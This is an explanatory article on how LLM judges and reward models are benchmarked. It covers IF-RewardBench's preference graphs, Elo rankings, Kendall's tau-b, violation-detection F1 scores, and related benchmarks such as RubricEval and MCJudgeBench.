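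Dominance doesn't require a choice of weights, because a response that dominates another has the higher weighted score for any weights above zero. If two responses have different labels and neither dominates, which one scores higher depends on the weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a set of criteria justifies from what an evaluator adds to get a winner. By that account, equal weights are a trade-off the evaluator has declared, not one the original criteria require.

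B and C would tie on average score, but that doesn't make them equally good. Decision analysts distinguish indifference, where the decision-maker regards two options as equivalent, from incomparability, where the evaluations conflict and the options cannot be compared (*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, 2026). B and C are incomparable, and a user could care a great deal about which one she gets.

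The same thing happens in the example that opens the paper by Wen and colleagues. The instruction asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, along with a list of those letters. One response, "I see three green trees in the street", comes with a correct list and satisfies every constraint. Another, about a small cat on a warm mat, has eight words and a correct list but uses 13 letters. A third, "She sees bees at the tree", uses only seven letters but has six words and no list. The second response has a higher average score than the third (3/4 versus 1/2), but neither dominates the other.

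### The human check of the arrows

A single wrong label can change several arrows. If the annotators had overlooked the Louvre in C, C would have tied with A and beaten B, so the graph would have lost a correct arrow and gained a wrong one. Each comparison uses about 11 labels on average, one per constraint for each of the two responses. If 2% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, about a fifth of the comparisons would include at least one wrong label.

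Wen and colleagues therefore had two annotators review every arrow, showing them both responses, their labels and the reasons for the labels. They kept an arrow only if both annotators accepted it, which left 9,145 arrows, or 71.2% of the total. The labels must have produced about 12,800 arrows, so the review removed about 3,700.

The check also handles some cases where yes-or-no labels are too crude. Suppose a user wants a formal letter of at most 100 words, and one response is formal but has 300 words while another is chatty and has 103. Both break the limit and only the 300-word letter has the right tone, so it dominates. However, it exceeds the limit by far more, which the guidelines list as a reason to remove an arrow. Annotators also removed arrows between responses that differed a lot in ways the checklist doesn't cover, such as writing quality, especially if the losing response was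 better in those ways.

The final graphs contain 6,011 responses, an average of 7.14 per graph instead of the original eight, because the graphs exclude responses without any arrows. The average graph has 10.86 arrows, out of 28 possible pairs among the original eight responses. To score a judge, Wen and colleagues compare its ranking with these arrows using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation. The preferred response is the longer one in 49.35% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer response would work about as well as guessing. The benchmark cost about $15,000 to build, or $1.64 per arrow.

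This selection keeps only pairs on which two people agreed, so it leaves out the pairs people found unclear, which a judge also has to score during training.

Removing arrows one at a time can also break transitivity. Pareto dominance is transitive, so if A beats C and C beats D, then A beats D. Every graph is therefore transitively closed before the human check, meaning that any two responses connected by a path of arrows are also connected by a direct arrow. The annotators might then remove the arrow between A and D, perhaps because they find D funnier, but keep the arrows between A and C and between C and D.

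The two remaining arrows still imply that A beats D, so a judge that gets both right must rank A above D. But if a judge gets one of them wrong and also ranks D above A, the second mistake isn't counted, because the arrow between A and D is missing. The check can't create a cycle by deleting arrows, so every graph has at least one ranking that agrees with all its arrows.

### Other ways to obtain an order

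To order every pair, a tester has to add something to the labels, such as weights or an order of priority. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses an order of priority for responses to legal questions. If the supplied documents contain the answer, the first check is whether each response attempts an answer, followed by whether the documents support it, whether it is correct and whether it is complete. The first check on which the responses differ decides the winner. This rule produced a winner in 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons, and the rest were ties.

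The choice of method can move a response a long way, as B shows in the museum example.

| Method | Order of the museum responses |
|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | A first, C above D, B anywhere below A |
| Equal weights | A, then B and C tied, then D |
| Half the weight on the Louvre ban, a quarter on each of the others | A, B, C, D |
| Priority to the voice, then length, then the Louvre ban | A, C, D, B |

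#### PointRubric: responses written to differ in quality

A tester can have models write good and bad responses on purpose instead of working out an order afterwards. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for the PointRubric benchmark in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They sampled 3,000 questions from OpenRubrics, a dataset of prompts with written criteria, and used GPT-4o to condense the criteria for each question to six. Two are hard requirements worth 3 points each and four are softer ones worth 1 point each, so a perfect response scores 10.

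Each question has four responses. GPT-4o wrote the full-score response, for which it received the criteria and had to satisfy them all, and the low-score response, which had to sound authoritative but miss the question. The partial response had to follow about half the criteria. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, wrote the last response without seeing the criteria. GPT-4o then labelled every response on every criterion. Xie and colleagues kept a question only if the full-score response got 10, the low-score response got at most 3, and at least one response scored between 2 and 8. After this filtering and some final checks, 1,042 questions and 25,008 labels remained.

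Only the top and bottom of the four roles have a fixed rank, and Xie and colleagues say that the roles are not four levels of quality. The partial responses averaged 6.39 points and the unguided ones 8.47, and 486 of the unguided responses scored 10, the same as the response designed to be best.

The weights also create ties between very different responses. A response that breaks one hard requirement gets 7 points, the same as one that breaks three soft ones.

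This method produces responses of widely varying quality without much human work, but it relies on planted errors, which Frick and colleagues avoided in PPE. GPT-4o also wrote many of the responses it labelled. A person relabelled 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of decisions, weighted by points. The two sets of labels gave the same winner in 48 of 50 pairs, none of which GPT-4o had scored as a tie.

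#### DeepResearch RewardBench: a complete order for up to four reports

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses sets in which every pair has a winner. The responses are research reports, often thousands of words long, that AI systems wrote after searching the web. The reports in a set come from different systems, unlike the responses in an IF-RewardBench set. Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini scored each report against weighted criteria. The researchers formed every possible pair, triplet and quadruplet of reports on the same question and ranked the reports in each by score.

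They kept only sets in which the reports had similar lengths and fairly close scores. When reports had separate scores for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, at least three of the four had to match the overall order. This resembles Pareto dominance, except that one of the four scores may go against the overall order.

Three annotators, each with a PhD or studying for one, then ranked each set independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The benchmark excludes sets without a consensus and has 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets. Liu and colleagues attribute the small number of quadruplets to the strict limits on length and difficulty. A complete order of eight responses, the number in an IF-RewardBench set, would be much harder to find under the same rules.

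One of their pairs shows what Pareto dominance can miss. The question compares reinforcement learning with distillation (training on a larger model's outputs) as ways to improve a small language model. The winning report covers five of nine criteria, for a weighted score of 10/18, and the losing report covers three, for 6/18.

Pareto dominance would give this pair no arrow, because the losing report includes experimental evidence for reinforcement learning on small models and the winner doesn't. That criterion has a weight of 2, and with the other weights unchanged, the losing report would win only if it were above 6. The Pareto rule would discard a comparison that has the same result under most reasonable weights.

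### What the graph leaves out

The human check in IF-RewardBench removes some arrows because of how severe the violations are but never adds any, so two responses with the same labels have no arrow between them, even if one is three words over the limit and the other is 300 over. A judge gets no credit for noticing this difference, although a user would certainly notice it.

The graph also leaves out the relative weight of constraints. An arrow holds for any positive weights, so it can't test whether a judge penalizes a forbidden ingredient in a recipe for someone with an allergy more than a missing heading. If one response has the ingredient and the other lacks the heading, they are incomparable, and the graph has no arrow between them.

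On average, about 17 of the 28 pairs in a set of eight have no arrow, because the labels are identical, the responses involve a trade-off or the annotators removed the arrow. GRPO needs a score for every response, so a judge can't leave these pairs undecided. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* avoids this for coding tasks by training on the partial order itself. Its method, POLPO, requires a dominated response to rank below the responses that dominate it and doesn't force an order on incomparable ones.

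## Scoring a judge's ranking against the graph

To compare a judge with a preference graph, a tester must first convert the judge's output into a ranking. How Wen and colleagues do this depends on the kind of judge and whether it receives the checklist. They then use Kendall's tau-b to measure how well the ranking agrees with the graph's arrows.

### From a judge's output to a ranking

A judge with a checklist examines one response at a time and checks all the constraints in a single pass. The response's score is the share of constraints the judge marks as satisfied. Many responses tie, because a checklist of five constraints allows only six scores. But if the verdicts are correct, two responses connected by an arrow never tie, because the better one satisfies at least one more constraint.

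A discriminative reward model works without the checklist and gives each response a number with several decimal places, so ties are rare.

A general language model without the checklist compares the responses two at a time. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and an average graph has seven responses, which make 21. Wen and colleagues adapted the MT-Bench prompt to put instruction following first. They also shuffled the positions of the responses and told the judge to ignore order and length unless they affected how well a response followed the instruction.

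To turn the results into a ranking, they used Elo ratings, following *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025). Arpad Elo developed the system in 1959, and chess players still use it. If responses $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected result for $i$ is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

After the comparison, the rating of $i$ changes to

$$R_i' = R_i + K(S_i - E_i)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ controls how far one result can move a rating. The other response's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The expected result is the Bradley-Terry probability on a different scale, with a lead of 400 points giving odds of 10 to 1.

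Suppose all the museum responses start at 1,000 and K is 32. If A beats B, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A would then gain more than 16 points for beating a higher-rated response and fewer for beating a lower-rated one.

The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* cannot declare a tie. Elo's original system has no ties either, but *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) cites an extension that adds them for ranking language models.

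In *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches* (2019), a paper on programming contests, a defining requirement is that a given rating represents the same skill over time. Ratings of responses can't meet this requirement, because each response competes only with others to the same instruction. So if a response to one instruction is rated 1,040 and a response to another is rated 1,020, the ratings don't show which response is better.

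Elo can also produce a wrong ranking from acceptable verdicts. Suppose a judge prefers A to each of the other museum responses, and also prefers B to C, C to D, and D to B. These verdicts agree with all four arrows, since the graph has no arrow between B and C or between B and D. But the verdicts on B, C and D form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all six verdicts.

The order of the updates determines where Elo breaks the circle. If A's three wins come first, followed by B's win over C, C's over D and D's over B, then D finishes at 986.1 and C at 985.5, which contradicts an arrow that the judge got right. If D's win over B comes first, followed by B's over C, C's over D and then A's three wins, C finishes at 985.5 and D at 984.0, which agrees with the arrow. Wen and colleagues don't report K or the order of the updates, so it is unclear how much this affects their scores. It probably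 matters most for judges that often contradict themselves.

A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, seven for eight responses, but it doesn't fully rank the losers. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested Elo and knockouts on sets of eight answers to maths problems. The 32B judge chose a correct answer for 90.3% of problems with Elo and 90.0% with a knockout, so the extra comparisons made little difference to selection. The researchers used Elo for reinforcement learning.

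### Kendall's tau-b

Kendall's tau-b compares two rankings pair by pair. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs that the judge orders correctly and $n_-$ the number it orders wrongly. Let $t_J$ be the number of pairs that only the judge ties, and $t_G$ the number that only the reference ranking ties. Then

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{(n_+ + n_- + t_J)(n_+ + n_- + t_G)}}$$

An arrow always has a winner, so $t_G$ is zero if only the arrows count. In the museum example, a judge that overlooks the Louvre in C gives A and C a perfect score, B 2/3 and D 1/3. It gets three arrows right (A over B, A over D and C over D) and none wrong, but it ties A with C. Its score is

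$$\tau_b = \frac{3-0}{\sqrt{3\times 4}} \approx 0.87$$

The table shows how other mistakes affect the score.

| Judge of the museum responses | Right | Wrong | Tied | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Misses the Louvre in C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Misses the Louvre in D | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Ranks D above C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 4 | undefined |

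Tau-b gives every arrow equal weight, so it can't show whether a judge's mistakes are at the top of the ranking or the bottom. Missing the Louvre in C lowers the score as much as missing it in D, although only the first mistake affects best-of-4 selection.

It is also fairly lenient about ties. The judge that ties A with C gets 0.87. If it broke the tie with a coin toss, it would score either 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 0.75. This favours judges that work from a checklist, because they tie more often than judges whose rankings come from Elo or a reward model.

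If a judge passes everything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the tester has to choose a value. Zero is the natural choice because the judge has provided no information about the order. Leaving graphs where this happens out of the average would make lenient judges look better than they are.

Without ties, tau-b is the share of correct pairs minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of correct pairs is $(1+\tau_b)/2$. The best score that any model achieved in the original IF-RewardBench tests, 0.609, would then mean that about 80% of pairs were correct. If a judge tied 20% of the arrows, the same score would mean that it got about 67% right and 13% wrong.

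### Pairs without an arrow

Wen and colleagues describe tau-b as a correlation between the judge's scores and the preference relations in each graph, which suggests that only pairs joined by an arrow count. They don't say how they treat the other pairs, and the guide to their published code lists the scoring scripts without explaining this step.

The alternative would be to count pairs without an arrow as ties in the reference ranking. Even a judge with perfect verdicts on the museum responses would score only 0.89, because it ranks B (2/3) above D (1/3) and the graph has no arrow between them. The judge that misses the Louvre in C would drop from 0.87 to 0.67.

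Judges that never give ties would lose the most under this rule. In a graph of average size, about half of the pairs have an arrow, so a judge that got every arrow right and gave no ties would score only about 0.70. The rule would also be strange because it would treat incomparable responses as equally good. The percentages below assume that only the arrows count.

### Ranking results on IF-RewardBench

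Wen and colleagues published these scores in March 2026, for models from 2025 and earlier. A dash means they report no score for that task.

| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
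| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | – | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B | – | 0.072 |

Each score is the unweighted average of the results for single requests, longer conversations and instructions with a system prompt, so the 202 conversations count as much as the 393 single requests. Small differences between scores mean little. If scores for individual graphs had a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.03, far more than the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini.

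The human score comes from new annotators and inspectors who followed the same procedure as the people who made the labels. Because they worked as a small team and checked their work, one person working alone might do worse. Without ties, 0.755 would mean that the team ordered about 88% of the pairs correctly. The score is noticeably short of perfect even though the benchmark keeps only arrows that two earlier annotators accepted. A judge could in principle beat the human score, but some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from constraints that people read differently.

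#### Which comparisons are fair

The last three judges in the table are dedicated reward models, which Wen and colleagues tested only without the checklist. A fair comparison for Skywork's 0.133 is the 0.513 of Gemini-3-Flash, the best general model under the same conditions. Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609 and the human 0.755 were achieved with the constraints listed. Skywork orders about 57% of pairs correctly and Gemini-3-Flash about 76%, where guessing would get 50%.

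So the gap is large even in a fair comparison, but it doesn't apply to every general model. Skywork, with 8 billion parameters, does about as well as Qwen-3-32B, which is four times as large, and beats Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It also needs only one score per response instead of 21 or 28 comparisons per instruction.

Every general model with both scores did better with the checklist, and the weaker models gained most. Without it, Gemini-3-Flash's score is 10% lower, GLM-4.6's is 36% lower, and Qwen-3-32B's is more than 50% lower. Wen and colleagues suggest that judges have difficulty finding the constraints in a complex instruction. This is plausible, but without the checklist the judge also compares pairs of responses instead of examining each one separately, and its ranking has fewer ties. A cleaner test would give the judge the checklist during the pairwise comparisons.

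Ranking tests and best-of-four tests can also favour different judges. When Wen and colleagues ran the Precise IF part of RewardBench 2, Skywork scored 64.4% and GLM-4.6 scored 51.3%. On IF-RewardBench, again without a checklist, GLM-4.6 scored twice as high as Skywork. A developer who relied only on Precise IF, which tests single constraints that code can check, would have picked the worse judge for ranking responses to more complex instructions.

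#### Newer models

Few later scores are available. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B without a checklist, and it scored 0.411, more than three times the score of the older and slightly larger Qwen-3-32B. With their Skill-RM method, the same model scored 0.524, just above Gemini-3-Flash. These results come from a separate set of runs that used the same metric.

A search found no IF-RewardBench scores for the leading general models of late 2026. Given the improvement between the two Qwen models, the best current judges could probably score well above 0.609, but new tests are needed to show whether they match the human score.

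### Getting the whole order right

Tau-b gives partial credit, so a judge can score well without ranking any set perfectly. If a judge swaps two neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking of four responses, it still gets five of the six pairs right and a tau-b of 0.67. Exact full-ranking accuracy scores this ranking zero, the same as a completely reversed one.

Liu and colleagues use this measure in DeepResearch RewardBench, their test of judges on long research reports. The measure suits their data because every set of reports has a complete order. They published the results in November 2026, but most of the judges date from 2025 or earlier. General models were given all the reports in a set at once, while discriminative reward models scored each report separately.

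| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Order of three | Best of four | Order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 17% | 25% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 80.6% | 83.3% | 70.3% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
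| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 66.7% | 47.8% | 66.7% | 30.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash finds the best of four reports 81% of the time but gets the whole order right only 31% of the time, a weakness that a best-of-four test would miss. However, there are only 33 sets of four, so Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct's score of 60.6% represents 20 correct orders and has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The results for the 138 sets of three are more reliable.

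GPT-4.1 is the best judge of pairs, with 91.9% accuracy, but it orders only 47% of the sets of three correctly. If it compared the reports in each set two at a time with the same accuracy and independent errors, it would get all three pairs right about 78% of the time. The sets of three may contain harder comparisons, but GPT-4.1 probably also does worse when one prompt contains several long reports. Ranking the reports by Elo ratings from separate comparisons might be more accurate.

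The order of the reports in the prompt matters too. When Liu and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy changed by up to 7 percentage points.

General models did much worse when they rated each report separately than when they compared reports, by an average of about 25 points for pairs and 28 for sets of four. With separate ratings, DeepSeek-V3 scored 50.6% on pairs, no better than guessing, and 16.6% on sets of four. The models gave most reports a score of 80 or 85, which produced many ties and reversed orders.

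On IF-RewardBench, by contrast, judges do better when they examine responses separately with a checklist than when they compare pairs without one. The two findings are compatible, because a judge can tell whether a response has exactly two sentences without seeing any other response, but it has no fixed standard for what deserves 80 out of 100. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that separate scoring needs detailed criteria that the judge can verify.

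Exact accuracy would be less useful for IF-RewardBench itself. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and most graphs don't determine a single one. A tester could instead check whether a ranking agrees with every arrow. In the museum example, 3 of the 24 possible rankings do, so a random guess would succeed 12.5% of the time. But that chance would vary greatly between graphs, and it would be 50% for a graph with a single arrow.

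### Rankings of the same responses under a reworded prompt

A user can express the same request in many ways, and the ranking of the responses shouldn't depend on the wording. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses in a set differ in style, such as how formal, detailed or technical they are. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt for which that response should be the best choice. In a set about armed robbery, for example, a terse and formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

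Each prompt also has two paraphrases. Zhou and Li count a judge as consistent when all three wordings produce the same ranking of the four responses. Three random rankings would match about 0.2% of the time. In the table, a listwise judge writes out the whole ranking at once, and a pointwise judge rates each response separately.

| Judge | Better of two | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
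|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, listwise | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, pointwise | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Skywork and the listwise Qwen3-235B are equally accurate, but Skywork keeps its ranking more than three times as often when the wording changes. A smaller listwise judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was consistent in only 1.6% of cases. Zhou and Li attribute the instability to the difficulty of choosing one of 24 orders in a single pass. Random variation in the model's output could also explain some of it, and giving the judge the same wording three times would show how much.

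A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always ranked responses from longest to shortest would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a milder case, since its pointwise rankings are four times as consistent as its listwise ones but much less accurate.

The measure can also be too strict. The labels identify only the best response for each prompt, so the other three have no correct order. If a judge swaps the third and fourth responses after a paraphrase, it fails even though neither ranking is known to be wrong. The 16.3% for Qwen3-235B therefore doesn't mean its choice of the best response changes in most cases.

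These swaps would still affect training, because GRPO uses the whole ranking. IF-RewardBench has only one wording of each instruction, so its tau-b scores can't show this kind of instability.

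## Testing whether judges notice violated constraints

A judge with a checklist ranks responses by adding up its verdicts on individual constraints, so wrong rankings come from wrong verdicts. Testers can also compare each verdict with a trusted label, which shows whether the judge misses violations or reports ones that don't exist. The choice of metric matters a lot because violations are much rarer than satisfied constraints.

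### Why plain accuracy misleads

The responses in IF-RewardBench satisfy 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would be right 74.6% of the time without detecting any violations. If the responses satisfied 95% of their constraints, the judge's accuracy would rise to 95%.

Some judges accept nearly everything, whether or not it contains mistakes. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether models notice mistakes in charts that other models generated with code. In one of its tasks, LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 98.1% of the correct charts but rejected only 9.4% of the faulty ones. If nine in ten charts were correct, its accuracy would still be 89%.

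Better metrics count the two kinds of mistake separately. Let $h$ be the number of violations that the judge flags and $m$ the number it misses. Let $s$ be the number of satisfied constraints that it passes and $f$ the number it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged constraints that are real violations, $h/(h+f)$, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags, $h/(h+m)$. Negative F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and positive F1 is the same measure for satisfied constraints:

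$$F1_{neg} = \frac{2h}{2h+f+m} \qquad\qquad F1_{pos} = \frac{2s}{2s+f+m}$$

Both denominators include the same number of mistakes, $f+m$. Since $s$ is usually much larger than $h$, those mistakes lower positive F1 far less than negative F1.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of violations that the judge flags and the share of satisfied constraints that it passes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h}{h+m}+\frac{s}{s+f}\right)$$

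Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. In the museum example, the responses satisfy eight constraints and violate four. A judge that misses the Louvre in C has $h=3$, $m=1$, $s=8$ and $f=0$.

| Judge of the museum responses | Accuracy | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the Louvre in C | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
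| Passes everything | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fails everything | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Negative F1 is low for a judge that passes everything, but it can be fairly high for one that fails everything. Balanced accuracy is 0.50 for both, the same as for random guessing.

F1 scores also depend on how common violations are. A judge that finds 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of satisfied constraints always has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but its negative F1 is 0.76 if a quarter of the constraints are violated and 0.59 if a tenth are. This makes negative F1 scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. The drop is still useful to developers because it reflects a larger share of false alarms, which is more than half of this judge's alarms when only a tenth of the constraints are violated.

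### F1 scores on IF-RewardBench

In March 2026, Wen and colleagues published both F1 scores for judges that received the checklist. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates calculated from those scores and the share of constraints that were satisfied (74.6%).

| Judge | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Violations found (estimate) | Satisfied constraints wrongly failed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
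| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% | 5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 54% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 37% | 4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 24% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.751 | 0.297 | 31% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 17% | 7% |
| Passing everything | about 0.85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

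These judges differ little in positive F1 but much more in negative F1. On positive F1, Qwen-3-32B does no better than a judge that passes everything, and even people reach only 0.923. Apart from Llama-3.1-8B, the judges wrongly fail similar shares of satisfied constraints, so the stronger ones do better mainly because they find more violations. Wen and colleagues also see weak detection of violations as the main limit on judges' performance. Even the human team missed about a third of the labelled violations, by this estimate.

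Llama-3.1-8B shows why a reader needs both scores. It has a higher negative F1 than Qwen-2.5-72B, but by these estimates it flags 31% of violated constraints and 26% of satisfied ones, which is close to guessing. Its ranking score is also half as high (a tau-b of 0.089 against 0.181). A coin toss would have a negative F1 of about 0.34, as good as Qwen-3-32B's, and only its positive F1 of about 0.60 would show that it was guessing.

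The estimates are rough because Wen and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each preference graph and then average the results. A typical graph has about 38 verdicts, of which about 10 concern violations. Suppose a judge raises no false alarms, finds 18 of the 20 violations in one graph, and misses the only violation in another. It scores 0.95 on the first graph and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.47, whereas pooling all the verdicts would give 0.92. Graphs with few violations therefore count as much in the published scores as graphs with many, and the true share of violations found is probably somewhat higher than the table suggests.

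### RubricEval: labels from language models

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) tested judges on 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a response and a single constraint. The constraints come from existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked them. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the responses without being told to make mistakes, so the violations occurred naturally.

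Human labels for so many items would have been expensive, so Pan and colleagues had language models supply them in three stages:

1. Four models served as base judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and assessed each response against its whole checklist. The researchers dropped every constraint on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges assessed each remaining constraint separately and gave reasons. The constraints on which they now agreed became the Easy part of the benchmark, with 2,034 items.
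3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the base judges' reasons for the constraints still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. If they agreed, the constraint went into the Hard part, with 1,452 items. If not, the researchers discarded it.

Before adopting this procedure, Pan and colleagues tested it on 506 human-labelled cases. Judges had disagreed on half of them, and the other half were versions of the same responses that GPT-4.1 had edited to reverse the correct verdict. When the four base judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. On disputed cases, their majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time and o3 alone was right 79.9% of the time, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were right 85.4% of the time when they agreed.

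Two people then checked 160 items from the finished benchmark, and their verdicts matched 85.0% of the labels. The trial's accuracy of 96.6% on Easy and 85.4% on Hard had suggested that about 92% of all the labels would be right. The margin of error for the 160 items is about 5.5 points either way, but even the top of that range is below 92%. The trial cases may have been easier than the real ones because their responses were edited.

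The table gives results on the Hard part, along with each judge's role in the labelling.

| Judge | Role in labelling | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | final labeller | 84.81% | 79.10% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | none | 83.04% | 79.51% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | none | 79.93% | 76.92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | none | 75.89% | 72.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | final labeller | 73.55% | 66.31% |
| GPT-5.1 | none | 72.28% | 68.23% |
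| GPT-4.1 | base judge | 63.08% | 57.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | base judge (experimental version) | 59.17% | 54.73% |
| GPT-4o | none | 55.97% | 49.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | base judge | 55.65% | 48.41% |

#### How the labelling affects the scores

The base judges' scores are low partly because of how the Hard items were selected. An item was included only if the four judges disagreed about it, so at least one of them was wrong on every item. Their average accuracy on those original verdicts therefore couldn't exceed 75%. This limit doesn't apply to other judges, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't be ranked fairly against GPT-5.1 on these items.

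Because GPT-4o had no part in the labelling, its result is better evidence that the items are hard. It scored 84.41% on Easy but only 55.97% on Hard, which is not much better than guessing. Pan and colleagues stress this result because many instruction-following benchmarks have used GPT-4o as their judge.

The bias for o3 goes the other way. Every label in the Hard part is a verdict that o3 gave after reading the base judges' reasons. When tested on the same items without those reasons, o3 got a balanced accuracy of 84.81%. So the score partly measures how often o3 agrees with itself. If o3 misreads a kind of constraint the same way each time, and DeepSeek-R1 shares the misreading, the test counts the mistake as correct and penalizes judges that read the constraint correctly.

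Still, the bias probably doesn't account for all of o3's lead. DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and scored only 73.55%, and o3 was also the best single judge on the disputed cases that people had labelled. Gemini-3-Pro's result is easier to interpret because it had no role in the labelling. It came within two points of o3 on balanced accuracy and scored slightly higher on macro-F1.

Wrong labels also limit how high a judge can score. If 15% of the labels here are wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 85%, so Gemini-3-Pro's 83% may leave little room for improvement.

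### MCJudgeBench: partial compliance and changing verdicts

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) includes a "partial" label alongside "yes" and "no", because a response can meet part of a constraint. For example, a user might ask for the addresses of three restaurants and get only two. People labelled 653 constraints from 141 instructions, marking 555 as yes, 65 as no and 33 as partial. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because stronger models would have broken fewer constraints. Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

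In one item, the user wants two sentences without the letter e. The response has two grammatical sentences, but the second contains "near", "lone" and "tree". The correct verdicts are yes for the number of sentences, yes for the grammar and no for avoiding the letter e.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of constraints on which the judge's verdict changed at least once in five identical runs.

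| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdict changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Answering yes every time | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
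| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% |

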